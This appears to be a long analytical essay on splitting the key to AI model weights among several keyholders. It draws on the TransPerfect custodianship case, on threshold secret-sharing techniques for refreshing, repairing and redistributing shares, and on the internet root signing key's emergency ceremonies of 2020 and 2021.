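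The Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe v. Elting* (2017) describes years of harassment and obstruction, much of it by Shawe. He intercepted Elting's mail, read her emails and falsified company records to keep her from reviewing them. Elting refused to pay lawyers who were defending the company in a patent case. The company had made no acquisitions since 2013, although these had generally accounted for at least 16.5 per cent of its annual revenue.

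The judge called part of their behaviour "mutual hostaging". Each would block the other's proposed acquisitions, hires or payments to shareholders until the other conceded something else. New York Business Divorce's *Locked in Corporate Hell* (2015) mentions one such episode in which Elting finally gave in. In single disputes like this, each was a holdout. Over time the refusals became a deadlock, because neither trusted the other enough to settle the matter through a bargain.

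In May 2014, Elting asked the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to intervene. The court first appointed a custodian to mediate and delayed its ruling for two months while Elting and Shawe negotiated. When the talks failed, the judge considered three options. Doing nothing would have left the deadlock to harm the company. A third director could have broken ties, but the two were young enough to go on fighting for decades, and the judge did not want "essentially perpetual oversight" of a private company. In August 2015 he chose the third option and ordered a sale.

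The custodian, Robert Pincus, served as a third director until the sale and could choose the winning bidder and sign the agreement on behalf of both owners, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018). He had judicial immunity, and the court would overturn his decisions only for an abuse of discretion. He and his advisers approached about 97 firms. In November 2017 he chose Shawe, who had fought the sale throughout, over the owner of TransPerfect's main competitor. Elting, who had requested the auction and was to receive about $287.2 million after tax, then opposed the outcome. The court approved the deal anyway, and the Supreme Court affirmed on 3 May 2018, as Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc* (2018) notes.

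The procedure ended the deadlock, kept the company whole and was expected to preserve almost all of its jobs, but it took nearly four years. Control passed from the two owners to a custodian, and then to the owner whose conduct the courts had criticised most. That may be acceptable for a translation company whose other owner left with a fortune. For model weights, the same remedy would turn a two-of-two scheme into a single key and give one party the sole control that the scheme existed to prevent.

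Lawyers still disagree about how bad a deadlock should be before a court intervenes. *Shawe v. Elting* (2018), a law review article named after the case, argues that the Supreme Court endorsed too broad a reading of "irreparable harm", one of the legal conditions for appointing a custodian. A similar phrase in a key scheme would lead to the same dispute, because a developer whose competitors are advancing can claim that almost any delay causes irreparable harm.

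### Tie-breakers and arbitrators

A tie-breaker could hold a tenth share that she may use only when the other nine keyholders are split. If five want to open the weights and four refuse, her share gives the five their quorum. But four keyholders can then no longer block access without her support, and anyone who captures her needs only five of the other nine instead of six. Because both sides know she will decide every close dispute, she can also demand as much for her consent as any holdout.

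The judge's objection to a third director applies here too. A tie-breaker works well for an occasional dispute, but if the same five keyholders oppose the same four every month, the tie-breaker effectively runs the project.

An arbitrator decides a single dispute and then has no further role. She need not hold a share, so corrupting her would not be enough to open the weights. But if she rules for the five, at least one of the four must still supply a share. A contract could impose a penalty for refusing, though a government that believes a model is dangerous might prefer to pay it. Pincus did not have this problem because he could sign for an unwilling owner. An arbitrator who could use the keyholders' shares in the same way would be able to open the weights alone.

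Arbitration also gives power to whoever appoints the arbitrator and words the question. "Has anyone shown that this model is dangerous?" and "Has the developer shown that it is safe?" can lead to opposite rulings on the same evidence. The keyholders should therefore agree on the burden of proof and a list of possible arbitrators before any dispute.

### Decisions that expire and quorums that fall

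A temporary decision can make agreement easier because the doubters risk less. Suppose the four countries that want to run the model offer the other five a 30-day trial with a limited number of users. If the results are bad, the five don't have to win a vote to stop it, because the permission lapses unless six countries renew it. This works only for reversible uses, so it can't be applied to releasing the weights to the public.

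An agreement also needs a default rule for when it expires. Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement, which members must replace within five years of developing AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The draft does not specify what happens if they cannot agree on a replacement. The United States would have little reason to agree quickly. If the interim rules continued, it would keep its majority of votes. If they lapsed, the other founders would lose their treaty rights, while half the computing capacity would remain on American territory.

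Another method is to lower the quorum over time, for example from six of nine keyholders to five after 30 days. If there are only two plans and nobody abstains, one side must then win. Shamir's scheme has no built-in way to do this, because five shares never reveal anything about a secret that requires six. A designer could add a tenth share and have a secure device publish it on day 30. Any five keyholders could then open the weights, but because a published share can't be taken back, they could also do so for any later purpose until the developer replaced the key and destroyed every copy of the weights encrypted under the old one. A device could avoid this by using the share for one approved request without revealing it, but everyone would have to trust the device.

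### Stalling until the fallback applies

The main objection to any automatic way out is that the side it favours will wait for it. Suppose a group of five keyholders values full access to a model today at 100 points and loses one point for each day of delay. The other four offer a compromise worth 70 points to the five. If the quorum falls to five after 20 days, waiting is worth 80, so the five reject the offer. The four must then offer at least 80 to get a deal, so the fallback changes the terms of the compromise even if it never takes effect.

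Postponing the fallback to day 60 makes waiting worth only 40, so the group should accept the compromise. An uncertain fallback can have the same effect. If an arbitrator will rule on day 20 and each side has an even chance of winning, waiting is also worth 40 on average. However, a long delay is harmful when the disagreement is sincere, and an arbitrator whose views are well known creates little uncertainty.

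TransPerfect shows that a party can obstruct a fallback and still benefit from it. Elting complained that Pincus had adjusted his valuation of the rival's bids for the risk that Shawe would sue. The Delaware Court of Chancery rejected her complaint, and a prudent seller might well have made the same adjustment. Even so, Shawe's readiness to sue made the rival's offer less attractive. The court could have barred Shawe from bidding, as Elting had asked, but considered that unduly punitive.

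A rule could instead require a vote to approve the fallback, so that a side that stalls gains nothing unless it can also win that vote. Under the 1950 UN resolution, a veto does not automatically send a dispute to the Assembly, and the United Nations University lists several crises in which nobody invoked the procedure, including the American intervention in Iraq in 2003. In the nine-country project, an ordinary majority would be a poor safeguard because the United States could supply it alone. Requiring approval from five of the other eight founders would prevent that, although those five might have their own reasons to favour one side.

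## Recovery: replacing lost shares and absent keyholders

When a keyholder loses her key share, the others can restore it, give a share to somebody new or change the quorum. A developer may call any of these recovery, but only restoring her share leaves the distribution of power unchanged. The table shows the effect of each on a six-of-nine scheme.

| Change | Needed to open | Enough to block |
|---|---|---|
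| Lost share restored to the same keyholder | 6 | 4 |
| Share passed to a successor | 6 | 4, but one keyholder is a different person |
| Tenth keyholder added | 6 | 5 |
| Absent keyholder removed, quorum unchanged | 6 | 3 |
| Absent keyholder removed, quorum lowered to five | 5 | 4 |

Four countries that oppose exporting a model can block it under the original rule, but not after a tenth keyholder who favours the export joins. If instead one of the countries in favour disappears and nobody lowers the quorum, any three of the four opponents can block the export.

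### Refreshing the shares

A thief who steals one share a year from a six-of-nine scheme has a quorum in the sixth year. To prevent this, *Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed replacing every share at regular intervals without changing the secret.

In the earlier example, any two of three keyholders can recover the secret 5, and their shares are 8, 11 and 14, the values of 5 + 3x modulo 17. To refresh them, the keyholders add a line that is zero at zero, such as 4x:

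f(x) = 5 + 7x (mod 17)

The new shares are 12, 2 and 9, and any two of them still give the secret, 5. An old share doesn't work with a new one. A thief who combines keyholder 1's old share, 8, with keyholder 2's new one, 2, gets a slope of −6, which is 11 modulo 17. Subtracting that slope from 8 gives −3, or 14 modulo 17, which is the wrong secret.

The three keyholders can generate 4x jointly, so no one of them has to choose it. Each picks a random line through zero and privately sends every other keyholder one value from it. If they pick 6x, 10x and 5x, the lines add up to 21x, which is 4x modulo 17. Keyholder 1 adds 6, 10 and 5 to her old share of 8 and gets 29, which is 12 modulo 17. She keeps 12 as her new share and erases the 8.

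If a secret has to last five years, weekly refreshes give a thief one week instead of five years to steal a quorum of shares. Nine governments are unlikely to manage a refresh every week, but they could do one whenever they renew a quarterly standing approval. A keyholder who misses a refresh has an outdated share and needs it repaired.

A refresh can also destroy the key. If keyholder 2 sends values from 1 + 10x instead of 10x, the new shares are consistent with each other but give the wrong secret, 6, and the weights are lost once everyone has erased the old shares. Herzberg and colleagues add a check that exposes a wrong value before anyone uses it. Their keyholders also store a fingerprint of every share, a number computed from the share that is impractical to reverse. They compare these fingerprints at the start of each period so they can find a damaged share before they need it.

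The guarantee that the key stays both safe and usable assumes that an intruder always controls fewer than half of the keyholders. With nine keyholders, that means at most four, so the guarantee fully covers quorums only up to five. In a six-of-nine scheme, an intruder who controlled five keyholders still could not read the key, but the other four would be too few to use it or repair anything.

### Rebuilding one lost share

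Suppose keyholder 3 loses his new share, 9. If keyholders 1 and 2 sent him their shares, he could compute the key. *Combinatorial Repairability for Threshold Schemes* (Stinson and Wei, 2016) describes how they can give him his own share and nothing else.

On a line, the third value is twice the second minus the first, so the missing share is 2 × 2 − 12 = −8, which is 9 modulo 17. Keyholder 1 contributes −12, which is 5 modulo 17, and keyholder 2 contributes 4. They disguise these contributions as follows.

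1. Keyholder 1 splits her 5 at random into 7 and 15, which add up to 22. She keeps the 7 and sends the 15 to keyholder 2. He splits his 4 into 13 and 8, sends her the 13 and keeps the 8.
2. Each adds up the two numbers they now hold. Keyholder 1 has 7 + 13 = 20, which is 3. Keyholder 2 has 15 + 8 = 23, which is 6.
3. They send 3 and 6 to keyholder 3, who adds them and gets 9.

Had keyholder 3 seen the original contributions, 5 and 4, he could have worked out the other two shares from them.

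With a quorum of six, repairing a lost share takes six helpers and 36 short messages, which is no burden for a group of nine keyholders. Stinson and Wei also give a method that needs fewer messages but larger shares. *A survey and refinement of repairable threshold schemes* (Laing and Stinson, 2018) compares further designs.

The keyholders should refresh all the shares after a repair, because a thief may have found keyholder 3's old device. They also have to verify who is requesting the repair, since anyone who successfully impersonates keyholder 3 receives a working share. The method began as a way to add a keyholder. With different multipliers, the same steps give a fourth keyholder the line's value at 4, which is 16, so software that can repair shares can also add keyholders.

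### Passing the key to a new group

A quorum can also transfer the key to an entirely different group, which can have a different quorum, without anyone computing the key. In Desmedt and Jajodia's method (*Redistributing secret shares to new access structures and its applications*, 1997), each old keyholder splits their own share among the new keyholders, who combine the pieces they receive into new shares.

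Keyholders 1 and 2 hold shares of 12 and 2. The secret is twice the first share minus the second, which is 24 − 2 = 22, or 5 modulo 17. Keyholder 1 hides her share in the line 12 + 3x and sends its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, reduced modulo 17 to 15, 1 and 4, to newcomers D, E and F respectively. Keyholder 2 does the same with the line 2 + 5x and sends them 7, 12 and 0. Each newcomer doubles the number from Keyholder 1 and subtracts the number from Keyholder 2, which gives D, E and F shares of 6, 7 and 8. These shares lie on the line 5 + x, so any two newcomers can recover the secret, 5.

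Keyholder 3 took no part and could not have stopped the transfer. Under a six-of-nine rule, any six keyholders can pass control to a group that excludes the other three. The rules may require eight signatures for a transfer, but six keyholders can still compute the key and use it however they choose unless tamper-resistant devices enforce the higher number.

The old shares keep working until enough holders erase them. Desmedt and Jajodia show that *n*−*k*+1 erasures are enough. With nine keyholders and a quorum of six, that is four, the same number as a blocking group. If only three keyholders erase their shares, the other six still have a quorum. Keyholders cannot prove that they kept no copy, so it is safer to re-encrypt the weights under a new key and destroy every copy encrypted under the old one.

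### When too few shares survive

All of these methods need *k* working shares. As Stinson and Wei point out, *k*−1 keyholders who could rebuild a missing share would then have *k* shares and could compute the secret. A technique that restored access for nine governments with only five working shares left would also let any five of them open the weights whenever they wanted.

Moti Yung, the trustee whose lost key ruined the IACR election, co-wrote the 1995 paper on refreshing and recovering shares. Its method could not have saved the election because there were no spare keys.

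*DNSSEC Key Restore* (Obser and Pels, 2025) describes the same limit for split backups of the keys that sign internet address records. But an operator can replace such a key by continuing to publish a saved copy of the signed records while introducing a new key. This works because the records are public and their signatures typically stay valid for many days.

For model weights, missing shares therefore have to be replaced while spare shares remain. If three of nine shares are missing and each of the others has a 5 per cent chance of being lost in a year, the chance of losing at least one more is about 26 per cent over a year but about 2.5 per cent over a month. Any of the six remaining keyholders could also hold out over the replacement.

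### Spare shares, recovery committees and sealed keys

A developer can prepare for larger losses by keeping a reserve outside the group of keyholders. The options differ most importantly in who can open the weights afterwards.

| Reserve for a six-of-nine scheme | Keyholders' shares it can lose | Who can open without six keyholders |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Nobody |
| One spare share in a vault | 4 | Whoever controls the vault, with any five keyholders |
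| Three spare shares in one vault | 6 | Whoever controls the vault, with any three keyholders |
| Recovery committee with its own four-of-five split of the key | 9 | Any four committee members |
| Whole key in a sealed safe | 9 | Whoever can open the safe |

If a reserve covers one more lost share, whoever controls the reserve needs consent from one fewer keyholder. In every row, the number of shares the scheme can lose plus the number of keyholders who must still consent equals nine.

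Sealing the safe does not change this, because a broken seal only shows that somebody has already had the chance to take the key. Bribing four committee members is harder than bribing one guard, but four members could open the weights even if all nine keyholders were present and refused. It would be safer to give the committee less power, with its five members holding a single spare share, split so that any four of them could reconstruct it. Using that share to open the weights would then take four members and five keyholders. The scheme would survive the loss of at most four shares.

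All these reserves work even when nobody has lost a share. A reserve that worked only when keyholders were really gone would threaten their veto much less.

### Proving that a keyholder is absent

Jointly owned cryptocurrency poses the same problem. *Paralysis Proofs* (Zhang, Daian and colleagues, 2018) considers a fund that three owners must all sign to spend. If one owner disappears, the other two can take control, but only after the missing owner fails to answer a public challenge. The design uses secure hardware whose own key can also spend the fund. If one owner, Bob, suspects that another, Alice, has gone, the procedure is as follows:

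1. Bob asks the hardware to remove Alice, which any owner can do alone. The hardware signs two transactions and gives him both.
2. Bob publishes the first transaction on the Bitcoin blockchain. It sets aside a tiny sum, such as 0.00001 bitcoin, which Alice can spend at any time with her own key.
3. If Alice spends it, she has shown that she is there. The second transaction needs the same tiny sum, so it is now invalid and she remains an owner.
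4. If she has not spent it after 144 more blocks, or about 24 hours, the second transaction becomes valid. Bob publishes it, and the fund moves to an address that no longer needs Alice's signature.

Zhang and colleagues tested both outcomes on Bitcoin's test network, and both worked as intended. The design relies on the hardware running its program correctly and keeping its key secret, although researchers had already found ways to leak data from the Intel hardware it used. The design also needs a secure blockchain that every owner can reach within a known time, and it assumes that incapacitated owners stay incapacitated.

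In the basic version, a thief who extracts the hardware's key can take the whole fund. A more cautious version uses a three-of-four scheme in which the hardware holds only the fourth share and releases it after a challenge goes unanswered. A thief who extracted that share would still need the shares of two owners.

The paper suggests using the same idea for decryption keys, but one of its safeguards would not work for them. The hardware has no reliable clock and cannot detect on its own whether Alice has answered. In Bitcoin, the network rejects the second transaction if she has. No network checks who decrypts a file, so hardware guarding a share of the key to model weights would have to check for her answer itself, and Bob could give it a false copy of the blockchain that left out her reply.

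Even with perfect hardware, the procedure handles some absences badly. A jailed keyholder cannot answer, so she loses her veto within a day, which helps a government that arrested her for refusing to approve access. If the police have also taken her device and password, they can answer in her name and keep her share. The problem is worse if each removal lowers the quorum by one. Jailing four keyholders would then turn a six-of-nine scheme into a two-of-five scheme, allowing two people to open the weights.

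Lowering the quorum can also take power from keyholders who are still present. Suppose any three of four owners can act and one disappears. The remaining three must then all agree, so each has a veto. Changing the rule to two of three still requires a majority, but it lets any two overrule the third. Zhang and colleagues would forbid this change because it takes away each remaining owner's right to a veto. A developer worried about holdouts would want it for the same reason, so the keyholders should decide whether to allow it before anyone disappears.

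A keyholder who is cut off from the network may also lose her place. The paper argues that no coalition can remove an owner who is present, but it assumes that she can reach the blockchain. With a 24-hour limit for answering a challenge, a country could lose its share during a two-day internet shutdown. A 14-day limit would be safer and still fit within a 30-day renewal period for a standing approval. A short limit also makes harassment easier. Unless the rules restrict challenges, Bob could challenge Alice every day, and if she had a 1 per cent chance of missing each one, she would have a 97 per cent chance of missing at least one in a year.

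The procedure works better against deliberate silence. A keyholder who ignores a challenge loses her share. Under a similar rule, the Polish deputy who objected and walked out in 1652 would have lost his vote. This seems fair, because answering takes little effort and does not commit her to approving anything. A keyholder who answers every challenge but refuses every request keeps her veto. For model weights, answering should also require using the share, for instance on a harmless test file. Otherwise a ministry that no longer had its share could go on answering for years.

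Zhang and colleagues propose a stricter version for companies that hold customers' cryptocurrency. A company that responds but refuses a withdrawal counts as absent, unless its hardware finds that the customer's password was wrong. This is workable because a machine can check a password. Applied to model weights, the same rule would count every principled refusal as an absence, because no machine can check whether a request to retrain a model is legitimate.

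### Who may declare a keyholder gone

In the scheme of Herzberg and colleagues, the keyholders are servers. A majority of honest servers can identify one that misbehaves, and the system's managers then restart it and install its new public key on the others. A manager can abuse this step to collect shares, although the paper describes the trust it requires as minimal because the managers see no secrets. The other servers use the new public key to encrypt the repaired share, so a manager who installs his own key under keyholder 3's name receives keyholder 3's share. If he does the same for five more keyholders, he has a quorum without anyone having agreed to open the weights.

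Under a six-of-nine rule, anyone who wants to replace a lost share would need six keyholders to help with each replacement. Those keyholders might agree to replace a share even if they would have refused to open the weights. Their help is not needed if a vault or device automatically releases a spare share when a keyholder is declared absent. In that case, if five keyholders want to open the weights and four refuse, whoever can declare one of the four absent can supply the sixth share.

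The developer's chief executive should not have the power to declare a keyholder absent, because he is one of the people that splitting the key is meant to restrain. Six keyholders would gain little from this power, since they can already open the weights, but five could use it to gain access that the scheme denies them. A declaration should therefore require at least six keyholders, or take effect only if the keyholder in question fails to answer a challenge.

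Someone also has to choose a keyholder's successor. In Forethought's nine-country project, each government could name its own official's successor, so that a death would not change which country held the share. But if two rival governments claimed to represent the same country, the other eight countries would have to recognise one of them, and that choice could decide whether a disputed request got the sixth share it needed.

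## Emergency access in practice: the internet's root signing key

Staff used the internet's root signing key twice during the Covid-19 pandemic without any of its outside keyholders in the room. They had discussed the options publicly beforehand and streamed both sessions, so outsiders can follow the emergency access step by step.

### What the key signs and who controls it

When someone types a website's name, a computer called a resolver, usually run by their internet provider, looks up the address in the Domain Name System (DNS). The search starts from the root zone, a list of the servers responsible for each top-level domain, such as .com or .nl. The root zone has carried digital signatures since 2010 so that resolvers can detect forged answers.

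The root key signs a small set of public keys, including the public half of the key that the company Verisign uses to sign the list. Resolvers store the public half of the root key and trust whatever they can trace back to it. This is why Arends (2026), in *Root KSK Rollover 2026*, calls the root key the system's single trust anchor. A thief with the private half could sign a false key in place of Verisign's, then send forged addresses to any resolver the thief could reach.

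Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the private half in security modules at two sites in the United States. Each module contains the whole private key. To switch a module on, PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires three of seven officers from the wider internet community, none of them affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. Four staff must also take part: an administrator and a witness, who enter the safe room together, and two others, who open the safes.

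With a quorum of three, it takes five officers to block a signing, and two separate groups of three could each carry one out. The rule therefore favours availability over a strong veto. The officers mainly watch staff use the key and vouch that they did so correctly.

A second group of seven outsiders, the recovery holders, guards the backup. PTI stores encrypted copies of the root key, and five of the seven must combine their shares to rebuild the key that decrypts those copies. They keep the shares in tamper-evident bags at widely separated places under their own control. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires each holder to prove once a year that they still have their share. If three holders lost their shares, nobody could use the backup, but the root key would still be in the modules and PTI would have time to issue new shares.

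PTI normally uses the root key every three months, at a public ceremony that produces signatures for the next quarter. Each signature is valid for at most 21 days, so resolvers would soon start rejecting the root's keys if the signatures ran out. When a ceremony is due, Verisign has at least 33 days of signatures left.

### A safe that would not open

PTI had scheduled a ceremony in El Segundo, California, for 12 February 2020. *Drilling for the KSK* (APNIC, 2020), an account by an officer who attended, describes what went wrong. Staff were replacing the locks on two safes because the manufacturer was discontinuing the old model. The first replacement went smoothly, but on the second safe the old lock accepted the combination and the bolt did not move.

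The manufacturer's remedy is to drill through the lock. A locksmith was expected to need a few hours. The job took about 20 hours across two days, partly because the drilling triggered defences built into the lock, according to an account by PTI's president, Kim Davies, that Kühne published in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. Three officers were able to stay on, and the ceremony took place on the evening of Saturday 15 February, without some optional steps. If the officers had needed to leave, PTI could have called everyone back later or changed the plan for the next ceremony, due in Virginia in May.

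The drilling removed a broken lock but left the officers' veto intact, because three of them still had to be there with their own keys. The three-day delay was harmless because PTI already had signatures in hand. The episode also exposed a gap in PTI's preparation. Its staff had plenty of practice in the ordinary procedure, but PTI had only contemplated drilling a safe, and in ten years of ceremonies it had never needed even its standby day.

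### April 2020: the officers stay at home

The next ceremony had to produce the signatures that the root would need from July. By late March, many of the officers could not travel. One of them, Moonesamy (2020), explained in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* that he had agreed to attend a ceremony in the middle of the year, but his country had suspended flights. PTI therefore faced a lockout, though there was no sign that any officer was refusing to take part.

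A quorum of three out of seven officers protects well against unrelated absences, but poorly against an event that keeps many officers away at once. If each officer has a 10 per cent chance of being unable to come, independently of the others, fewer than three will be available for about one ceremony in 5,700. If a pandemic raises each officer's chance of absence to 80 per cent, PTI will lack a quorum 85 per cent of the time.

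On 26 March, Davies sent three options to a mailing list for DNS engineers. PTI could hold the ceremony on 23 April as planned, with officers from around the world. It could choose another date and use only officers who lived in the United States. Or it could follow its disaster procedure and have about six staff do the work, with the officers watching remotely. PTI was already concentrating on the third option. Staff would then need three officers' credentials. Davies wrote that the officers could send in the keys to their safe deposit boxes, or staff could drill the boxes open.

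Davies had written that the officers, suppliers and auditors broadly supported the plan. Sergey Myasoedov replied that using the credentials without the officers present would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement, and advised PTI to avoid it. He objected to both methods, but only drilling a box lets staff proceed without an officer's consent, since an officer who posts a key has agreed to its use.

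PTI chose to ask for the keys. No published account shows whether Myasoedov's objection influenced that choice. Four officers sent their keys, one more than the quorum. According to Domain Incite, a news site about the domain-name industry, the officers wrapped the keys in opaque material, sealed them in tamper-evident bags and posted them to four different employees, who stood in for the officers. On 14 April, Davies announced that PTI would hold the ceremony in California with as few people as possible (*Update on KSK Ceremony 41*, 2020). On 22 April, he pointed the engineers to written answers to their questions and to the place where the script and live stream would appear (*Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, 2020).

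As a last resort, ICANN's plans also allowed for suspending signing of the root zone, which Domain Incite called the "nuclear option". This would have been the only choice left if the ceremony had not taken place by 19 June. The DNS had worked without a signed root until 2010, so people could still have reached websites, but resolvers everywhere would first have had to stop requiring signatures.

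The ceremony went ahead on 23 April. Staff signed for three quarters instead of one, so that PTI would not need another ceremony until about February 2021. The page for IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* has the script, the signing logs and footage from three audit cameras. (IANA is the older name for the functions that PTI performs.)

Signing nine months ahead created a new risk, because a valid signature is usable as soon as somebody has it. PTI therefore withheld the later sets. Its cryptographic key manager, Pavez (2020), reported handing the last set to Verisign on 16 November, nearly seven months after the ceremony. Under current policy, PTI may make such extra signatures only if Verisign agrees and executives of both organisations approve. It must keep them at one of its secure sites and in an offsite store until they all expire within 180 days.

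PTI added some of these safeguards late. The policy's change log dates the provision for extra signatures to 7 April 2020, 16 days before PTI used it. On 4 November, more than six months after signing for all three quarters, PTI added the rules on how to store the signatures and which managers must approve. Two of the quarters had already begun by then. PTI seems to have handled the signatures carefully in the meantime, but it was still writing its emergency rules during the emergency.

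In December, Pavez (2020) announced that ICANN's board had approved a second, similar ceremony, with seven local staff and another nine months of signatures. It took place on 11 February 2021, as Atohoun (2021) confirmed the next day in *Root KSK ceremony 42 on Feb 11, 2021*. The two ceremonies, held with no outside officer in the room, produced eighteen months of signatures, which would normally have taken six ceremonies. Normal ceremonies resumed only in 2022, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026).

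### What the 2025 procedure allows

PTI reviews its emergency rules every year. The version of October 2025, PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), still allows staff to drill the officers' boxes. If too few officers can attend and at least one site is open, the steps are as follows:

1. Staff tell the officers that a ceremony is necessary.
2. If the current signatures will last long enough, staff choose a later date.
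3. If they will not, staff prepare to go ahead without the officers. Where time permits, they arrange for officers to send in their box keys, using sealed packaging, couriers and written statements to record who had each key.
4. Staff film the event and create attestations, which are formal statements of what took place. They drill any box they need and cannot open with a key.
5. They check that the signing request is the one Verisign sent, sign it and return the result.
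6. Once three officers can attend in person, PTI holds an extra ceremony, makes a new set of signatures and hands out new box keys.

Drilling keeps the root key in service. Other emergencies require a new one.

| What has happened | What staff may do | Root key afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Too few officers can attend, but a site is open | Postpone, borrow box keys or drill | Same |
| Neither site is usable | Make a temporary key elsewhere | New |
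| Someone has stolen or worked out the key | Destroy it if possible and make another | New |
| Every module has failed, but the backup and recovery holders are available | Rebuild the key from the backup | Same |
| Every module has failed, and the backup or the recovery holders are unavailable | Make another key | New |

PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) sets the timetable for replacing a lost or stolen key. PTI must be able to publish an interim key within 48 hours, and must give resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. These periods total 32 days, and Verisign has at least 33 days of signatures when a ceremony falls due, so the margin can be as small as one day. A formal ceremony to create the permanent replacement follows within 90 days. The automatic method of introducing a new key requires the old private key, so if the old key is lost, operators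 have to install the replacement by hand.

Under the rules on drilling, PTI does not count a problem as a disruption if a reasonable postponement would solve it, so an officer's late flight would not justify drilling. The procedure applies when officers are "unavailable" but does not define the word. If five officers stayed away in protest at something PTI planned to sign, staff could describe them as unavailable and follow the same steps.

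A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives decides which emergency plan applies, so the organisations that the officers watch also decide when to proceed without them. The procedure requires filming and attestations but doesn't specify who must sign the attestations, how many cameras must run or when the public may see the footage. PTI was generous on these points in 2020, but a less open management could do much less and still comply.

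### How much of the veto is physical

The same tools would work without an emergency. Each officer keeps a metal key to a safe deposit box, but the box is in PTI's own safe and holds the smart card that helps to activate the module. The card needs a PIN, which is the same for every card and appears in PTI's published policy. The four staff who can enter the room and open the safes could therefore drill three boxes and use the root key.

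They would have trouble keeping the drilling secret. PTI logs and films every entry to the secure areas, and independent auditors examine the operation. Each card is in a numbered bag that shows whether anyone has opened it. An officer who arrived at the next ceremony would also find a hole in her box. PTI itself runs the cameras and keeps the logs, so hiding the drilling would require help from more of its staff, and probably a plausible explanation for the damaged boxes. The policy calls undetected theft or use of the private key "completely unacceptable".

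PTI's own figures allow a rough estimate of the protection the officers add. Its practice statement assumes that 5 per cent of the people in trusted roles are dishonest and aims for less than a one-in-a-million chance of a successful conspiracy. If each person's dishonesty is independent of the others', the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38 per cent. Removing the need for officers therefore makes a conspiracy about 266 times as likely, whatever the chance of finding enough dishonest staff. Cameras and auditors should deter most of the dishonest people, but in a staff-only ceremony they also have to make up for the officers' absence.

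The recovery holders have a firmer veto over the backup. Their shares are in places that PTI does not control, so staff could not get them by drilling in California. This would be the better model for keyholders who are supposed to restrain a developer. But if the recovery holders cannot act, staff cannot fall back on drilling, a problem that PTI avoided in 2020.

### Discontinued hardware and a planned change

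PTI generated a new root key in 2023 but retired it before it signed the root. Wessels of Verisign and Arends of ICANN explain that the manufacturer's support for the security modules had ended, so the key would have outlasted the supported hardware. PTI bought modules from a different supplier and generated another key, called KSK-2024.

Abandoning an unused signing key causes little disruption. But if a supplier stopped supporting the modules that held the key to a developer's encrypted weights, the developer would have to assemble a quorum, decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them under a key held in new hardware, all while the old devices still worked. The end-of-support date is usually known in advance and should be in the keyholders' calendar.

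PTI began publishing the public half of KSK-2024 in January 2025, 21 months before the key was due to start signing. ICANN (2026) explained that the long overlap gave resolver operators time to adopt the new key. A resolver that trusts only the old key stops accepting signed answers after the change. ICANN had postponed the first such change by a year, from 2017 to 2018, because measurements suggested that many resolvers might not be ready.

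The new key took over on 11 October 2026. ICANN announced on 15 October that it had completed the change on schedule and was assessing reports of some affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from the Japanese domain registry JPRS. PTI is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated complaints in the first days. One administrator reported undelivered email on servers running older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, and the owner of an ASUS router found that its software recognised only the old key.

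The change was therefore a success, though these are early reports and some faults may take longer to appear. Changing a key would be easier for a developer in one respect, because nobody outside the company has to install anything when it re-encrypts its weights. It could make the change in days. The difficult part would be destroying every copy encrypted under the old key. PTI never has to destroy old signatures because they expire.

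### What carries over to model weights

The most useful idea to borrow is approving work in advance. In April 2020, the officers allowed staff to use their cards once to produce signatures for particular keys on particular dates, so a signature for January 2021 could not be used for anything else. A standing approval is broader, because it leaves a working key to the weights in secure hardware.

Keyholders could copy the narrower version by approving a specific job. Suppose a developer expects to need a safety repair while a border closure keeps the keyholders apart. A quorum could approve the exact training program and dataset beforehand, identified by digital fingerprints, and the hardware would release the key to that program alone. This works only for jobs the developer can specify in advance, so it suits restarts and planned tests better than repairs to undiscovered faults. It still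 depends on the hardware, but the hardware could reject any other job by simply comparing fingerprints.

Keyholders who approve in advance also lose their veto. The officers had no formal part in releasing the signatures that PTI had withheld, so from April to November 2020 an officer who changed their mind could have objected but had no formal power to stop a release. A scheme for weights can reduce this problem by giving that power to a few keyholders or to a second organisation. PTI's policy does the latter by requiring Verisign's agreement to make extra signatures.

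PTI's openness would be harder for an AI developer to copy. PTI published its options four weeks before the ceremony, while critics could still object and officers could still send their keys. A developer could not safely publish the layout of the building where it decrypts its weights. But it could give every keyholder the full emergency plan and the recordings in confidence, and disclose publicly that it had used the plan. The keyholders could then catch an abuse, although the public would have to trust their account.

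Because ceremonies were frequent, PTI's staff and the officers knew each other and the routine. They had also dealt with a failure in February 2020, two months before they needed to improvise. The 20 hours of drilling show that the time estimates in a written plan can be far off. A developer should therefore rehearse the emergency route too, and time it.

The root key is also easier to manage than a key to model weights would be. PTI can replace the root key, whereas losing the key to the weights means losing the weights. The officers rarely have anything to decide. Everyone wants the root signed, and the published accounts of 2020 and 2021 mention no officer who refused. Four officers posted their keys because they agreed with the plan, but a government that opposed an export of model weights would withhold its share. The case is therefore good evidence about absent keyholders and almost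 none about holdouts, capture or deadlock.

Misuse of the root key is also easier to detect and stop than misuse of stolen weights. To exploit the key, a thief has to send forged signatures to somebody, and anyone who receives one can save it and prove that it came from the real key. An attack on a single victim might go unnoticed for a while, but each use risks exposure, and PTI can respond by revoking the key. Someone who copies decrypted weights can run them in private for years. The developer may never learn of the copy, and cannot revoke it even after finding out.

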